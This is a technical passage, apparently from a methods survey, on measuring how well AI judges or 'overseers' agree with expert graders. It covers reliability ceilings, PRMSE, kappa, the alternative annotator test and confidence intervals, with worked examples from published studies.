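The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of several experts' grades. The table starts from R = 0.64 for one expert. Its last column gives the lowest MAE to expect, in units of the standard deviation of a single expert's error.

| Experts averaged | Reliability | Ceiling for r | Quadratic kappa of a perfect overseer | MAE of a perfect overseer |
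|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.46 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.25 |

An overseer with an r of 0.70 against one expert would have an r of about 0.80 against the average of three, without having improved. Raw correlations from studies that use different numbers of experts therefore aren't comparable.

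Averaging several expert grades for each output raises the measured correlation but doesn't necessarily make it more informative. Suppose we can collect 300 expert grades, either one for each of 300 outputs or three for each of 100. If we already know the reliability of the grades, the standard error of the corrected correlation is about 0.037 with one grade per output and 0.039 with three. The two designs are about equally precise, but we still need some repeated grades to estimate the reliability.

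Parkinson, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing*, worked through these steps with real ratings. The raters were members of the public, who gave 3,669 ratings from 1 to 5 for how safe they would feel in 494 street scenes. An AI system sorted the same scenes into three levels of risk. To estimate reliability, the researchers split each image's raters at random into two halves and correlated the halves' averages. Over 2,000 random splits, the mean correlation was 0.356. Each half has only half of the ratings, so the Spearman–Brown formula converts this into a reliability of 0.525 for the full average. (The paper gives the square root of 0.525 as 0.737, but it is 0.725.)

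The system's correlation with the average ratings was 0.262, or 0.36 after correction. Its correlation with single ratings was 0.125. The paper estimates the reliability of one rating at 0.138, which gives a corrected value of 0.34. The two corrected values nearly agree, as expected from the formula, though images with many ratings have more weight in the single-rating value.

The ceiling doesn't explain the system's weak results, however. A second system, which had done 44% better on a standard test set, correlated at only 0.250 with the same ratings. The two systems' predictions correlated at just 0.155. There was clearly room for a better system, although Parkinson and colleagues suggest that a shared external limit was holding both back. Both were at about a third of the ceiling, and the published correlations imply that an equally weighted average of their standardized predictions would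 have reached 0.34.

### Limits for kappa, absolute error and rank correlations

Each statistic has its own limit, so dividing a kappa or a rank correlation by √R is wrong.

Quadratic kappa also depends on the spread of the scores. A perfect overseer's scores have a variance of σ<sub>t</sub>², which is smaller than the variance of the expert grades. If the two sets of scores have the same mean, its kappa is 2R/(1 + R), or 0.78 when R is 0.64. Stretching its scores to match the spread of the expert grades would make them less accurate but raise kappa to 0.80, the highest expected value for any overseer whose errors are unrelated to the experts'.

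When disagreement is measured in points, errors in the expert grades set a floor on RMSE and MAE. A perfect overseer differs from the expert grade only by the expert's error, so its RMSE is σ<sub>e</sub>. If the errors are normally distributed, its MAE is √(2/π) × σ<sub>e</sub>, or about 0.8σ<sub>e</sub>. In the running example, the expert grades have a standard deviation of 2.55, so a reliability of 0.64 would give a σ<sub>e</sub> of 1.53 and an MAE floor of 1.22 points.

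We can also calculate the RMSE floor from the difference between two experts' grades. This difference contains two independent errors, so its variance is 2σ<sub>e</sub>², and the floor is the RMSE between the experts divided by √2. Two experts graded 48 proofs for Ospanov and colleagues, and the RMSE between them was 1.09 points. This implies a floor of 0.77 points for an overseer checked against one of them.

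The MAE floor is less certain because it depends on how the errors are distributed. If they follow a bell curve, the floor is also the experts' average gap divided by √2. But proof graders often agree exactly and occasionally differ a lot, which doesn't fit a bell curve. For any distribution, a perfect overseer's MAE lies between half the experts' average gap and the full gap. These two experts differed by 0.62 points on average, so the floor is between 0.31 and 0.62.

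Rank correlations have no general formula, since an error only affects them if it changes the order of two outputs or creates or breaks a tie. How often that happens depends on how closely the outputs are spaced. Here are two cases with the same reliability of 0.64:

| Distribution of true quality | r | Spearman's ρ | Kendall's tau-b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.59 |
| Half worthless, half perfect | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.67 |

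The values are for a perfect overseer, with bell-shaped errors and no rounding of the expert grades. Real expert grades sit on a short scale with many ties, so we have to simulate the limit:

1. Choose a distribution of true quality and a distribution of errors that together reproduce the observed grades and the observed disagreement between experts.
2. Draw a true quality for each output, add an error and round the result to the grading scale.
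3. Calculate the rank correlation between the true qualities and the simulated grades.
4. Repeat this many times and take the average.

The perfect overseer's scores also need rounding if the real overseer has to use the same scale. Several distributions may fit the observed grades equally well, so the simulation is worth running with more than one.

### PRMSE

Researchers in automated essay scoring have a statistic that estimates the error against true quality directly. The proportional reduction in mean squared error (PRMSE) compares an overseer with a constant guess at the average true quality:

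PRMSE = 1 − (average of (x − t)²) / σ<sub>t</sub>²

A perfect overseer gets 1 and the constant guess gets 0. We can't observe t, but random expert error adds the same amount, σ<sub>e</sub>², to the overseer's squared error and to the variance of the expert grades. Subtracting it from both gives

PRMSE = 1 − (RMSE² − σ<sub>e</sub>²) / (σ<sub>y</sub>² − σ<sub>e</sub>²)

where RMSE is the overseer's error against the expert grades and σ<sub>y</sub>² is their variance. If the reference is the average of k experts, σ<sub>e</sub>²/k replaces σ<sub>e</sub>².

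The calculation requires double grading, because a single grade per output can't show how much of the variance is error. Two experts independently grade a random sample of the outputs, and half the average squared difference between their grades estimates σ<sub>e</sub>². Researchers will overestimate the error if they only double-grade difficult cases, and underestimate it if they use grades that the experts have already discussed with each other. For the proofs of Ma and colleagues, we would therefore need the grades from before the experts' discussions.

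Suppose a second expert graded the eight outputs in the running example and the average squared difference between the two experts' grades was 1, so σ<sub>e</sub>² is 0.5. The expert grades have a variance of 6.5, and overseer C's squared error is 0.75. Subtracting σ<sub>e</sub>² from both gives overseer C a PRMSE of 1 − 0.25/6 = 0.96. Without this correction, it would be 1 − 0.75/6.5 = 0.88. Overseer B's squared error is 4, which gives a corrected PRMSE of 0.42.

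PRMSE falls if the overseer's scores are offset or use the scale badly, whereas a corrected correlation is unaffected by either. If we first rescale the overseer's scores with the best-fitting straight line, PRMSE equals the square of the corrected correlation. For the overseer with an r of 0.70 and a reliability of 0.64, that is 0.49/0.64 = 0.77. PRMSE is negative when the overseer is worse than the constant guess. Tian and colleagues, who used PRMSE alongside quadratic kappa for school tests, cite a value of −0.62 from earlier work on AI grading of short answers, where the squared error was 62% larger than that of the constant guess.

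### Comparing an overseer with the experts

Papers often report that an AI judge agrees with the experts better than the experts agree with each other. This comparison is misleading if it measures the judge against the average of many experts' grades but each expert against only one other expert.

In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu (2026) asked 16 managers to rate ten AI-written business decisions from 1 to 5 on four criteria, for 40 ratings each. The Spearman correlation between pairs of managers averaged 0.158. The AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had a correlation of 0.715 with the managers' average. The researchers conclude that the judge follows the experts' shared opinion more consistently than any single expert follows another.

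If we treat 0.158 as the reliability of one manager, which is only approximately right for a rank correlation, the average of 16 managers has a reliability of 0.75, and the ceiling on correlation with that average is 0.87. We would expect one manager to correlate with the average of the other 15 at √0.158 × √0.738 = 0.34. The judge's 0.715 should be compared with 0.34 rather than 0.158, so the judge is ahead by a factor of about two instead of four and a half.

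The managers' agreement may also be low because their ratings averaged 4.58 out of 5, which leaves little room for real differences between the decisions. The judge's average was 3.53, and only 57.5% of its scores were within one point of the managers' average. Expert noise can't explain a difference this large between the two averages, because averaging 16 managers over 40 ratings would remove nearly all of the noise.

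*MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, which tests whether a jury of AI models can check facts in hospital discharge summaries, uses a fairer baseline. It compares each of seven physicians with the majority vote of the other six, then averages the seven results. Including the physician's own vote would inflate the agreement. For example, if a single expert's grades have a reliability of 0.64, they correlate at 0.87 with an average of three experts' grades that includes them, but at only 0.71 with the average of the other two. An overseer that correlates at 0.70 with one expert would correlate at 0.77 with the average of those same two. The overseer would look worse than the expert if its 0.77 were compared with 0.87, but comparing it with 0.71 shows that it is better.

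### When the correction goes wrong

The attenuation formula requires the overseer's errors to be unrelated to the expert's. If they are related, the correction moves the estimate in the wrong direction. Overseer A is an extreme case because it adds two points to every expert grade and so copies the expert's errors. With the error variance of 0.5 assumed above, the reliability is 6/6.5 = 0.92 and the ceiling is 0.96. A's correlation with the expert is 1.00, so its corrected correlation is 1.04, which is impossible. Its actual correlation with true quality is 0.96, the same as the expert's. The PRMSE formula is also wrong for A, giving 0.42 when the correct value is 0.25. Errors could also be related if the expert sees the overseer's score before grading, or if developers train an AI judge on that expert's past grades.

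A bias that all experts share is harder to detect, because repeated grading measures only how far experts agree with each other. Suppose the grades have a total variance of 1, of which 0.64 comes from the correctness of the proofs, 0.18 from a shared liking for polished writing, and 0.18 from random error. Two experts' grades then correlate at 0.82. An AI judge that rewards correctness and polish exactly as the experts do would have a correlation of 0.91 with one expert, equal to the ceiling, and a corrected correlation of 1.00, but its correlation with correctness alone would be 0.88. Adding more experts doesn't help if they all overlook the same kind of mistake.

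A small double-graded sample also makes the reliability estimate imprecise. If two experts grade 30 outputs and their grades correlate at 0.64, the 95% confidence interval for the reliability runs from about 0.36 to 0.81. The table shows how this uncertainty affects the result for the overseer with an r of 0.70, ignoring uncertainty in the 0.70.

| Double-graded outputs | Interval for reliability | Ceiling for r | Corrected correlation |
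|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.36 to 0.81 | 0.60 to 0.90 | 0.78 to 1.16 |
| 300 | 0.57 to 0.70 | 0.75 to 0.84 | 0.84 to 0.93 |

With 30 outputs, we can't tell whether the corrected correlation is clearly below 1 or above 1, the highest value a true correlation can take. Researchers should report the uncorrected correlation, the reliability and an interval for the corrected correlation. They can get the interval by resampling the outputs and recalculating the uncorrected correlation and the reliability each time.

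A corrected correlation above 1 may result from chance, shared errors or an underestimate of reliability, as well as from a calculation error. Capping it at 1 hides the sign of a possible problem. It also biases averages over several data sets downwards, because it lowers some estimates that are too high by chance but leaves those that are too low unchanged.

Estimates of reliability are often too low when the people who regrade answers know less than the original graders. In *IMProofBench* (Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues, 2025), mathematicians write research-level problems and grade AI proofs of them from 0 to 3. For 43 questions, several people graded answers independently, which produced 144 pairs of grades. The grades were identical in 56.2% of the pairs and within one point in 89.6%. The second figure is high partly because the scale is short, since two people choosing among the four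 grades at random would be within one point 62.5% of the time.

The paper doesn't give a correlation between graders, so we can't calculate a ceiling for r. But we can use the percentages to estimate an RMSE floor of between 0.6 and 0.8 points, assuming that all graders were equally accurate, which they probably weren't. When Schmitt and colleagues examined the disagreements, they found that the second grader had sometimes marked a proof as wrong because they didn't know that a result it cited exists. The problem's author was less likely to make this mistake.

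Suppose the authors' grades have a reliability of 0.81 and the second set of grades has a reliability of 0.49. The two sets would correlate at √(0.81 × 0.49) = 0.63. If we mistook 0.63 for the reliability of the authors' grades, we would calculate a ceiling of √0.63 = 0.79 instead of the correct √0.81 = 0.90. An overseer whose scores correlate at 0.75 with the authors' grades would then look almost perfect, with a corrected correlation of 0.94 instead of 0.83.

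### Splitting the items by expert disagreement

We can compare the overseer with people separately on clear and disputed items instead of correcting for disagreement. *Beyond Correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) did this with MNLI, a data set in which five people labelled each item by deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The overseer was Claude 3 Sonnet, an AI model from that year, and its answer to each item was the most common of 20 attempts. The statistic was Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure like kappa that can handle more than two raters.

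| Items | Share of items | Agreement among people | Judge's agreement with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five people agree | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four of five agree | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Fewer agree | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |

Over all items, the judge seemed to agree with people as well as they agreed with each other. But on the items where all the people agreed, it did clearly worse. It seemed to do well overall because of the disputed items, where even a random label can do well. If two people disagree, a third label either matches one of them or differs from both, and even then it agrees with them no less than they agree with each other. Elangovan and colleagues confirmed this with simulated data, in which a random labeller seemed to match or beat human agreement when many items were disputed.

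The judge also usually made the same mistake each time, since its repeated answers agreed with each other at 0.96. Taking the majority of several answers would therefore not have corrected most of its errors.

However, the 1.00 is a result of how the researchers selected the items. They chose these items because people agreed perfectly on them, and selecting items for disagreement likewise guarantees the low values for disputed items. A fairer measure is how often another person would have agreed with a unanimous group, which we can estimate from the shares in the table. If the one dissenter on a four-to-one item was equally likely to be any of the five people, then any given four were unanimous on 58% + 5% = 63% of the items. The fifth agreed with them on 58/63 = 92% of these.

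The judge chose the unanimous label on 89% of the unanimous items. That is probably only a few points worse than another person would have done, since a sixth person would agree with five unanimous people slightly more often than a fifth agrees with four. On SNLI, a similar data set, the same calculation gives about 91% for another person, but the judge reached only 80%, so the split does show a real weakness there.

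The same approach works for graded outputs. We could compare an overseer's MAE on proofs that two experts graded identically with its MAE on the rest. For a fair human baseline, a third expert who played no part in sorting the proofs would have to grade both groups. The identically graded proofs may include many with 0 or 7 points, which are easier to grade, so a low error on them would be weak evidence that the overseer grades partial solutions well.

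### Changing the reference

With several experts, researchers have to decide which grade or combination of grades counts as right. The choice can matter more than the quality of the overseer. Chen, Wen and Zulkernine (2025), in *A Multiagent Summarization and Auto-Evaluation Framework for Medical Text*, had four medical experts compare 246 pairs of summaries and choose the better one or call a tie. GPT-4 Turbo made the same comparisons. Its agreement with the experts depended on the reference:

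| Reference | GPT-4 Turbo's agreement |
|---|---|
| The expert it agreed with least | 37% |
| The expert it agreed with most | 51% |
| Majority of the four experts | about 51% |
| At least one of the four experts | 83% |

The paper's headline result is that GPT-4 Turbo matched at least one expert on 83% of the pairs, but this is a very lenient test. All four experts agreed on only 19% of the pairs, and at least three agreed on 54%. On most of the others, at least two of the three possible answers therefore counted as right. These percentages imply that a judge picking answers at random would have matched at least one expert on 60% to 76% of the pairs. Against the majority, random answers would have been right 33% of the time. GPT-4 Turbo did better than chance on both measures, but 83% is much less impressive when random answers might have scored as high as 76%.

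When a judge gets credit for matching any expert, adding an expert can raise its agreement but never lower it. The increase is largest when the new expert disagrees with the others, so a judge can get a better result because the experts are worse. Adding experts to a majority vote makes the reference more stable, but the vote can produce an answer that no expert gave. Chen and colleagues recorded a tie when two experts preferred one summary and two preferred the other. GPT-4 Turbo also called a tie on 12 such pairs, which counted as agreement with the majority but as disagreement with every expert.

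Measured agreement also depends on who the raters are. Two people without medical training jointly judged the pairs from three of the five data sets. On these pairs, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the non-experts 64% of the time and with the experts 51% of the time. The experts and non-experts agreed with each other on only 38%. A study that used the non-experts as its reference would have reported agreement 13 percentage points higher for GPT-4 Turbo.

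Published studies are hard to compare for the same reason. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected 13 correlations between AI judges and medical experts, which ranged from 0.40 to 0.94 with a median of 0.69. A correlation of 0.69 would be 86% of the ceiling if the reference grades had a reliability of 0.64, but 71% if they had a reliability of 0.95. Without knowing the reliability of each study's grades, we can't tell how much of the variation in these correlations reflects better or worse judges.

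All these corrections treat disagreement between experts as error, which is sometimes wrong. Suppose half of all experts would give a proof 7 points because they accept a step without further explanation, and the other half would give it 5. Under the model, the proof's true quality is 6, a grade that none of them would give. An overseer that always gives 7 in such cases follows a defensible standard, but its grade is one point too high under the model. With medical summaries, one expert may value brevity and another completeness. The experts in Chen and colleagues' study had average kappas between 0.04 and 0.24 on the five data sets, and different priorities probably explain part of this disagreement.

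Having the same expert grade some outputs twice can separate carelessness from a difference in standards, which more double grading by different experts can't do. If experts repeat their own grades closely but still differ from each other, they are applying different standards. It would then be better to settle the disputed point in the rubric, or to report the overseer's agreement with each group of experts separately. For questions of taste, Elangovan and colleagues suggest comparing the whole distribution of the judge's answers with the distribution of people's answers. This suits a judge meant to represent a range of readers, but it is less useful for an overseer that must decide whether a particular proof passes.

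## Matching the statistic to the use of the scores

Which of the three imaginary overseers is best depends on how we use the scores. The table gathers their results from the earlier sections. "RMSE after rescaling" is the error that remains after we convert an overseer's scores with the best-fitting straight line.

| Statistic | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offset | +2.00 | +1.00 | 0.00 |
| Mean absolute error | 2.00 | 1.75 | 0.75 |
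| ICC(A,1), absolute agreement | 0.788 | 0.548 | 0.949 |
| Linear kappa | 0.407 | 0.300 | 0.739 |
| Quadratic kappa | 0.765 | 0.515 | 0.942 |
| ICC(C,1), consistency | 1.00 | 0.586 | 0.942 |
| Pearson's r | 1.00 | 0.962 | 0.942 |
| Spearman's ρ | 1.00 | 0.951 | 0.898 |
| Kendall's tau-b | 1.00 | 0.882 | 0.741 |
| acc<sub>eq</sub> | 1.00 | 0.786 | 0.821 |
| RMSE after rescaling | 0.00 | 0.69 | 0.85 |

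C is best on the first five rows and A on the other six. B is never best, but it beats C on four rows.

### Replacing a grade, choosing an answer, comparing systems

If the overseer's score will replace the expert's grade, its level matters, so the relevant rows are the offset, the MAE and a coefficient of absolute agreement, such as ICC(A,1) or weighted kappa. C is clearly the best overseer for this purpose.

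The answer can change if the score only decides whether an output passes. With a pass mark of 6, the experts pass outputs 7 and 8. A passes both but also wrongly passes output 6, which is one error. C wrongly passes output 6 and wrongly fails output 7, which is two errors. With a pass mark of 5, A makes one error and C makes none. An overseer that will make pass-or-fail decisions should therefore be tested at the pass mark it will use.

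If the overseer will choose among several answers to one task, only their order matters. The statistic should compare outputs within tasks and count ties, because an overseer that ties the best answers leaves the choice among them to chance. Suppose the eight outputs all answer one task and we want the best one. A and C both choose output 8, which the experts graded 7. B gives its top score to outputs 6, 7 and 8, and a random choice among these has an average grade of 6. The relevant row is therefore acc<sub>eq</sub>, which puts C above B. With enough tasks, researchers can also report the average expert grade of the chosen answers, as Ma and colleagues did when graders picked one proof out of 16.

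If the scores will be used to rank AI systems, the best choice is pairwise accuracy over system averages. Agreement on single outputs is a poor substitute, because scores can agree well with expert grades and still be biased for or against particular systems. The running example is too small to test this, because its two systems form only one pair.

### When recalibration makes A the best choice

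A's only fault is a constant offset. Once we have estimated it from some expert grades and subtracted it, A is the best overseer for every use above. The test has to use outputs that played no part in estimating the correction. Suppose we estimate it from outputs 1, 3, 5 and 7 and calculate the MAE on outputs 2, 4, 6 and 8:

| Correction | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 | 1.75 | 0.50 |
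| Subtract the offset | 0.00 | 1.75 | 1.00 |
| Fit a straight line | 0.00 | 0.91 | 1.29 |

B needs the straight-line correction because its main problem is a narrow range. Both corrections make C worse. C has no offset over all eight outputs, but it happens to score the first four half a point too low on average, so correcting for that adds an error. Four grades are too few for a real recalibration, but a correction based on 40 can also add error, on a smaller scale.

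Recalibration also fails if the end of the scale forces the overseer to give outputs of different quality the same score. On a scale that ends at 10, A would have to give a 10 to every output that deserves an 8, 9 or 10, and no correction could separate them.

A more common problem is that the offset differs between kinds of output. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of German legal reasoning. Three reviewers with legal training graded each of 45 solutions to exam cases on a scale from 0 to 100, without knowing who or what had written it. Six AI judges scored the same solutions. The table shows each judge's offset from the reviewers' average, and the standard deviation of its differences from that average on the AI-written solutions.

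| Judge | Offset, human-written | Offset, AI-written | Standard deviation, AI-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.0 | −0.5 | 16.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −2.1 | +1.4 | 11.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.6 | +6.9 | 13.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +2.1 | +5.8 | 17.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +6.8 | +18.2 | 8.4 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | +8.7 | +16.7 | 13.5 |

On AI-written solutions, Gemini 3.1 Pro resembles overseer A, with the largest offset of the six judges and the smallest variation around it. These figures imply an RMSE of about 20 points for Gemini and 16 for GPT-5.4-mini. Subtracting Gemini's offset of 18.2 points would reduce its RMSE to about 8, but subtracting the 6.8-point offset estimated from human-written solutions would reduce it only to about 14. With six judges and only 15 AI-written solutions, Gemini's low variation may be partly luck. On human-written solutions, its differences varied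 slightly more than GPT-5.4-mini's.

Nagl and colleagues also subtracted each judge's offset from its scores for a larger set of solutions by 12 AI systems. The judges' pass rates ranged from 58% to 88% before the correction and from 46% to 62% after it. Gemini's pass rate fell from 74% to 46%, while that of GPT-5.4-mini, which had almost no offset, stayed at 62%. Gemini's scores probably needed a linear correction instead of a constant one, because its average score was 13.5 points higher than GPT-5.4-mini's for the strongest system but almost the same for the weakest.

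### How papers choose their statistics

Few papers explain how their statistic fits the intended use of the scores. Rao and Callison-Burch audited 24 papers on AI judges and automatic evaluators. They classified 11 as mainly about graded scores, seven as about choices between two answers, three as about yes-or-no verdicts, and three as covering panels of judges or a mixture of scales. The papers on graded scores mostly report correlations. The audit's short descriptions mention no offset or mean absolute error for any of the 24, though they may leave some out. The papers treat ties, refusals and invalid answers differently, and almost never present the treatment as a deliberate choice. JUDGE-BENCH, a collection of 20 data sets, is an exception in that it matches the statistic to the type of score, using kappa for categories and Spearman's ρ for graded scores.

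The choice of correlation can decide which evaluator ranks first, as it did for the translation metrics in the section on ties. A researcher who tries several correlations and reports the most favourable one can therefore make a preferred evaluator look better than it is.

When a rubric has several criteria, we also have to choose whether to average the kappas for each criterion or pool the verdicts. Rao and Callison-Burch give an example with two yes-or-no criteria. One applies to 80% of outputs, and the judge has a kappa of 0.9 on it. The other applies to 5%, and the judge's kappa is 0.2. The average kappa is 0.55. Pooling all the verdicts into one table gives a kappa of about 0.89, assuming that judge and expert say yes equally often. The pooled kappa is high partly because the judge knows that one criterion applies far more often than the other, just as knowing which tasks are hard raises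 a pooled correlation. Someone who saw only the 0.89 couldn't tell that the judge is nearly useless on the rarer criterion, which may be the one that matters most.

### BenGER's set of statistics

Nagl and colleagues chose each of their statistics to detect a failure that the others miss. They compare the judge's scores with the reviewers' average using Pearson's r, Spearman's ρ and the MAE. They add kappa for the pass-or-fail decision at 50 points, since a judge can follow the grades well and still be wrong near the pass mark. They use the ICC only among the reviewers, to measure how reliable the reference is. These are the results for their main judge, GPT-5.4-mini:

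| Statistic | 30 human-written solutions | 15 AI-written solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson's r | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Spearman's ρ | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| MAE, in points out of 100 | 10.8 | 13.1 |
| Kappa, pass or fail | 0.60 | 0.40 |

This design is better than most, and reporting the two groups separately is particularly useful. But the paper's abstract gives only the r of 0.76 and the kappa of 0.60, without saying that they come from the human-written solutions. The right-hand column is more relevant because the benchmark uses the judge mainly to score AI systems. Noisier expert grades don't explain the weaker results in that column, because the reliability of the average of three reviewers was 0.87 for AI-written solutions and 0.84 overall.

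The design also doesn't directly test the benchmark's main product, its ranking of 12 AI systems. Experts graded 15 AI solutions, only one or two for most systems, which is too few to average by system. The researchers instead compared the main judge's ranking with those of the other five judges and found Spearman correlations between 0.92 and 0.97. The ranking therefore doesn't depend much on the choice of judge, but all six judges could share a bias that legal experts don't have.

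### The alternative annotator test

None of these statistics directly answers whether a judge could take a reviewer's place. Calderon and colleagues proposed a test for this in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) and applied it to six AI models on ten data sets, where models could sometimes replace people. Nagl and colleagues used it as their main criterion. It works as follows:

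1. Leave out one reviewer and treat the others who graded the same solutions as the reference.
2. For each solution, check whether the judge or the left-out reviewer is closer to the reference. A tie counts for both.
3. Take the share of solutions on which the reviewer was at least as close as the judge, and subtract the share on which the judge was at least as close as the reviewer. The result is the reviewer's advantage.
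4. Test whether the advantage is smaller than an allowance ε, which lets a cheaper judge be slightly worse. *BenGER* uses 0.15.
5. Repeat this for every reviewer and correct for the number of tests. The winning rate ω is the share of reviewers for whom the test succeeds, and the judge passes if ω is at least 0.5.

For example, GPT-5.4-mini was at least as close as one reviewer on 68% of 19 human-written solutions, while the reviewer was at least as close on 32%. The reviewer's advantage was −0.37, far below the allowance, and the test succeeded. Against another reviewer the shares were 48% and 52%, and the evidence wasn't strong enough for the test to succeed. The test succeeded for three of the five reviewers, so GPT-5.4-mini's ω was 0.60 and it passed. Claude Opus 4.7 also passed with 0.60, and the other four judges failed. On AI-written solutions all six judges failed, and GPT-5.4-mini's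 ω was 0.

The test has a fair baseline because it compares the judge and the reviewer with the same other people. Its main weakness in practice is that it needs many grades from each reviewer. In *BenGER*, each reviewer had graded between 7 and 21 of the solutions in a test, while Calderon and colleagues recommend 50 to 100. When Nagl and colleagues left out two solutions that one judge hadn't scored, GPT-5.4-mini's ω rose from 0.60 to 0.80. The 95% interval for its ω runs from about 0.2 to 0.95 (the paper gives the lower end as both 0.15 and 0.20). Nagl and colleagues therefore call the pass a promising direction and not an established result.

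The same caution applies to failures, because an ω of 0 means only that the data couldn't show the judge to be good enough, not that it is worse than a reviewer. On AI-written solutions, GPT-5.4-mini was at least as close as one reviewer on six of nine solutions (67%), and the test still didn't succeed. The average over reviewers is more informative here. The judge was at least as close as the left-out reviewer 41% of the time, compared with 62% on human-written solutions, so it probably did do worse.

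The winning rate, ω, is not useful when many reviewers each grade only a few items. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) had 288 people rate ten pairs of texts each. A test on ten pairs has little power, so the paper left out ω and reported only how often the judge did at least as well as the left-out reviewer.

*AltRA-Test* (2026) objects that the original test was made for data in which the same people annotate every item, and proposes a version without this requirement. The new version draws a random sample of items and a few human annotations for each, then replaces one of those annotations with the judge's. The judge passes if the members of these mixed panels agree with each other about as well as the members of the all-human panels do. According to the paper, about 100 items are often enough, and AI models passed in about half of the real cases, with the result depending mainly on the task.

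The original test is also limited because it counts only how often the judge is closer, not by how much. A judge that is slightly closer than the reviewer on seven solutions out of ten, and wildly wrong on the other three, would do well. The MAE or RMSE should therefore accompany ω. Passing also shows only that the judge's scores are consistent with those of the reviewers, who may share a mistake.

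### The two-step rule of *Judge's Verdict*

*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) uses a different rule for the same purpose. Three people and 54 AI judges compared 1,994 answers with reference answers, and the people scored each answer 0, 0.5 or 1. A judge first needs a Pearson correlation of at least 0.80 with the people's average score. The paper then takes the judge's average kappa with the three people, subtracts the average kappa between the people, and divides by the standard deviation of the people's kappas. The paper calls a judge "human-like" if the result, z, is between −1 and 1, and "super-consistent" if it is above 1.

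Of the 54 judges, 36 passed the first step and 27 passed both, 23 of them as human-like and four as super-consistent. The second step, which uses kappa, would have selected the same 27 judges on its own, because every judge with a correlation below 0.80 had a z of −2.38 or lower. Correlation alone isn't enough, since nine judges passed the first step but failed the second. GPT-4o, for example, had an r of 0.82, but its kappa of 0.73 was too far below the human average.

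The alternative annotator test measures whether a judge is good enough, whereas this rule mainly checks whether it is typical. The standard therefore depends on how similar the people are to each other. If the kappas between the three pairs of people are 0.78, 0.80 and 0.82, their standard deviation is 0.016, and a judge counts as human-like if its kappa is between 0.784 and 0.816. If the kappas are 0.75, 0.75 and 0.90, the average is still 0.80, but the range widens to between 0.73 and 0.87. One careless person among the three could produce this pattern, and the rule would then accept weaker judges.

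With only three people, the standard deviation is also a very rough estimate. The human-like judges in the study had kappas between 0.753 and 0.806, so differences of a few hundredths decided which judges passed. Han, Titericz and colleagues leave open whether the super-consistent judges are more reliable than people or miss subtleties on which people reasonably differ. Settling this would take a set of answers whose correct scores are known, not more agreement among the judges and people.

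### How much a result could change by chance

All the statistics in this section vary from one sample of outputs to another. For Pearson's r, we can calculate a 95% confidence interval by hand. We convert r to ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)], add and subtract 1.96/√(n − 3), and convert both results back to the scale of r. With an r of 0.60 on 50 outputs, the interval runs from 0.39 to 0.75. With the same r on 200 outputs, it would run from 0.50 to 0.68.

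By this formula, the r of 0.76 on 30 human-written solutions in *BenGER* has an interval from 0.55 to 0.88, and the r of 0.64 on 15 AI-written ones has an interval from 0.19 to 0.87. These correlations alone are weak evidence that the judge is worse on AI-written solutions, although it may well be.

Results for systems are even less certain because there are fewer of them. In Han and Kim's comparison of nine systems, taus of 0.89 and 0.67 differ by only four of the 36 pairs, and moving one system four places in a ranking would reverse that many. *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation* (Wei, 2019) recommends at least five systems for a correlation over system averages. Five is a bare minimum, because with five systems r must exceed 0.88 to differ significantly from zero.

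Gao and colleagues ranked their 32 evaluators on random halves of the data. The two rankings had an average tau of 0.77 when they used Pearson's r over all outputs, but only 0.49 when they used Spearman's ρ over system averages. At 0.49, roughly one pair of evaluators in four is in the opposite order in the two rankings.

The formula for the interval around r assumes that the outputs are independent. They usually aren't, because an overseer that misunderstands a task may misjudge every answer to it. Suppose 50 outputs consist of five answers to each of ten tasks, and the contributions to r from answers to the same task correlate at 0.3. The 50 outputs then contain about as much information as 23 independent ones, and the interval around an r of 0.60 widens to between 0.25 and 0.81.

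Resampling by task takes this into account and works for any of the statistics. We draw tasks at random with replacement until we have as many as in the original data set. For each drawn task, we keep all the outputs and their grades on every criterion. We then recalculate the statistic. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval.

The right unit to resample depends on what makes the scores related. Nagl and colleagues estimated that AI assistance raised people's scores by 15.7 points. The interval was 11.3 to 20.0 when they resampled single solutions, 11.1 to 20.6 when they resampled tasks, and 9.6 to 22.4 when they resampled participants, who had often written several solutions each. They reported the last interval, which was the widest. If the conclusion is meant to hold for new AI systems as well as new tasks, the systems need to be resampled too.

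### Comparing two overseers on the same outputs

Two overseers can differ significantly even if their confidence intervals overlap. When both score the same outputs, the same hard cases and errors in the expert grades affect both, so much of the chance variation cancels in the difference between them. Wei recommends the Williams test, which compares two correlations with the same human scores and accounts for the correlation between the overseers' scores. For example, if two overseers have correlations of 0.70 and 0.60 with the expert on 50 outputs, the difference is significant if their scores correlate with each other at 0.9 (p = 0.04) but not if they correlate at 0.5 (p = 0.32).

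A permutation test works for other statistics as well. Gao and colleagues toss a coin for each output to decide whether to swap the two overseers' scores, then recalculate the difference in the statistic between the overseers. They repeat this 1,000 times, and the p-value is the share of repetitions in which the difference is at least as large as the observed one. Swapping all the outputs of a task together would preserve the dependence between them. For correlations, the two overseers' scores also have to be on a common scale before swapping.

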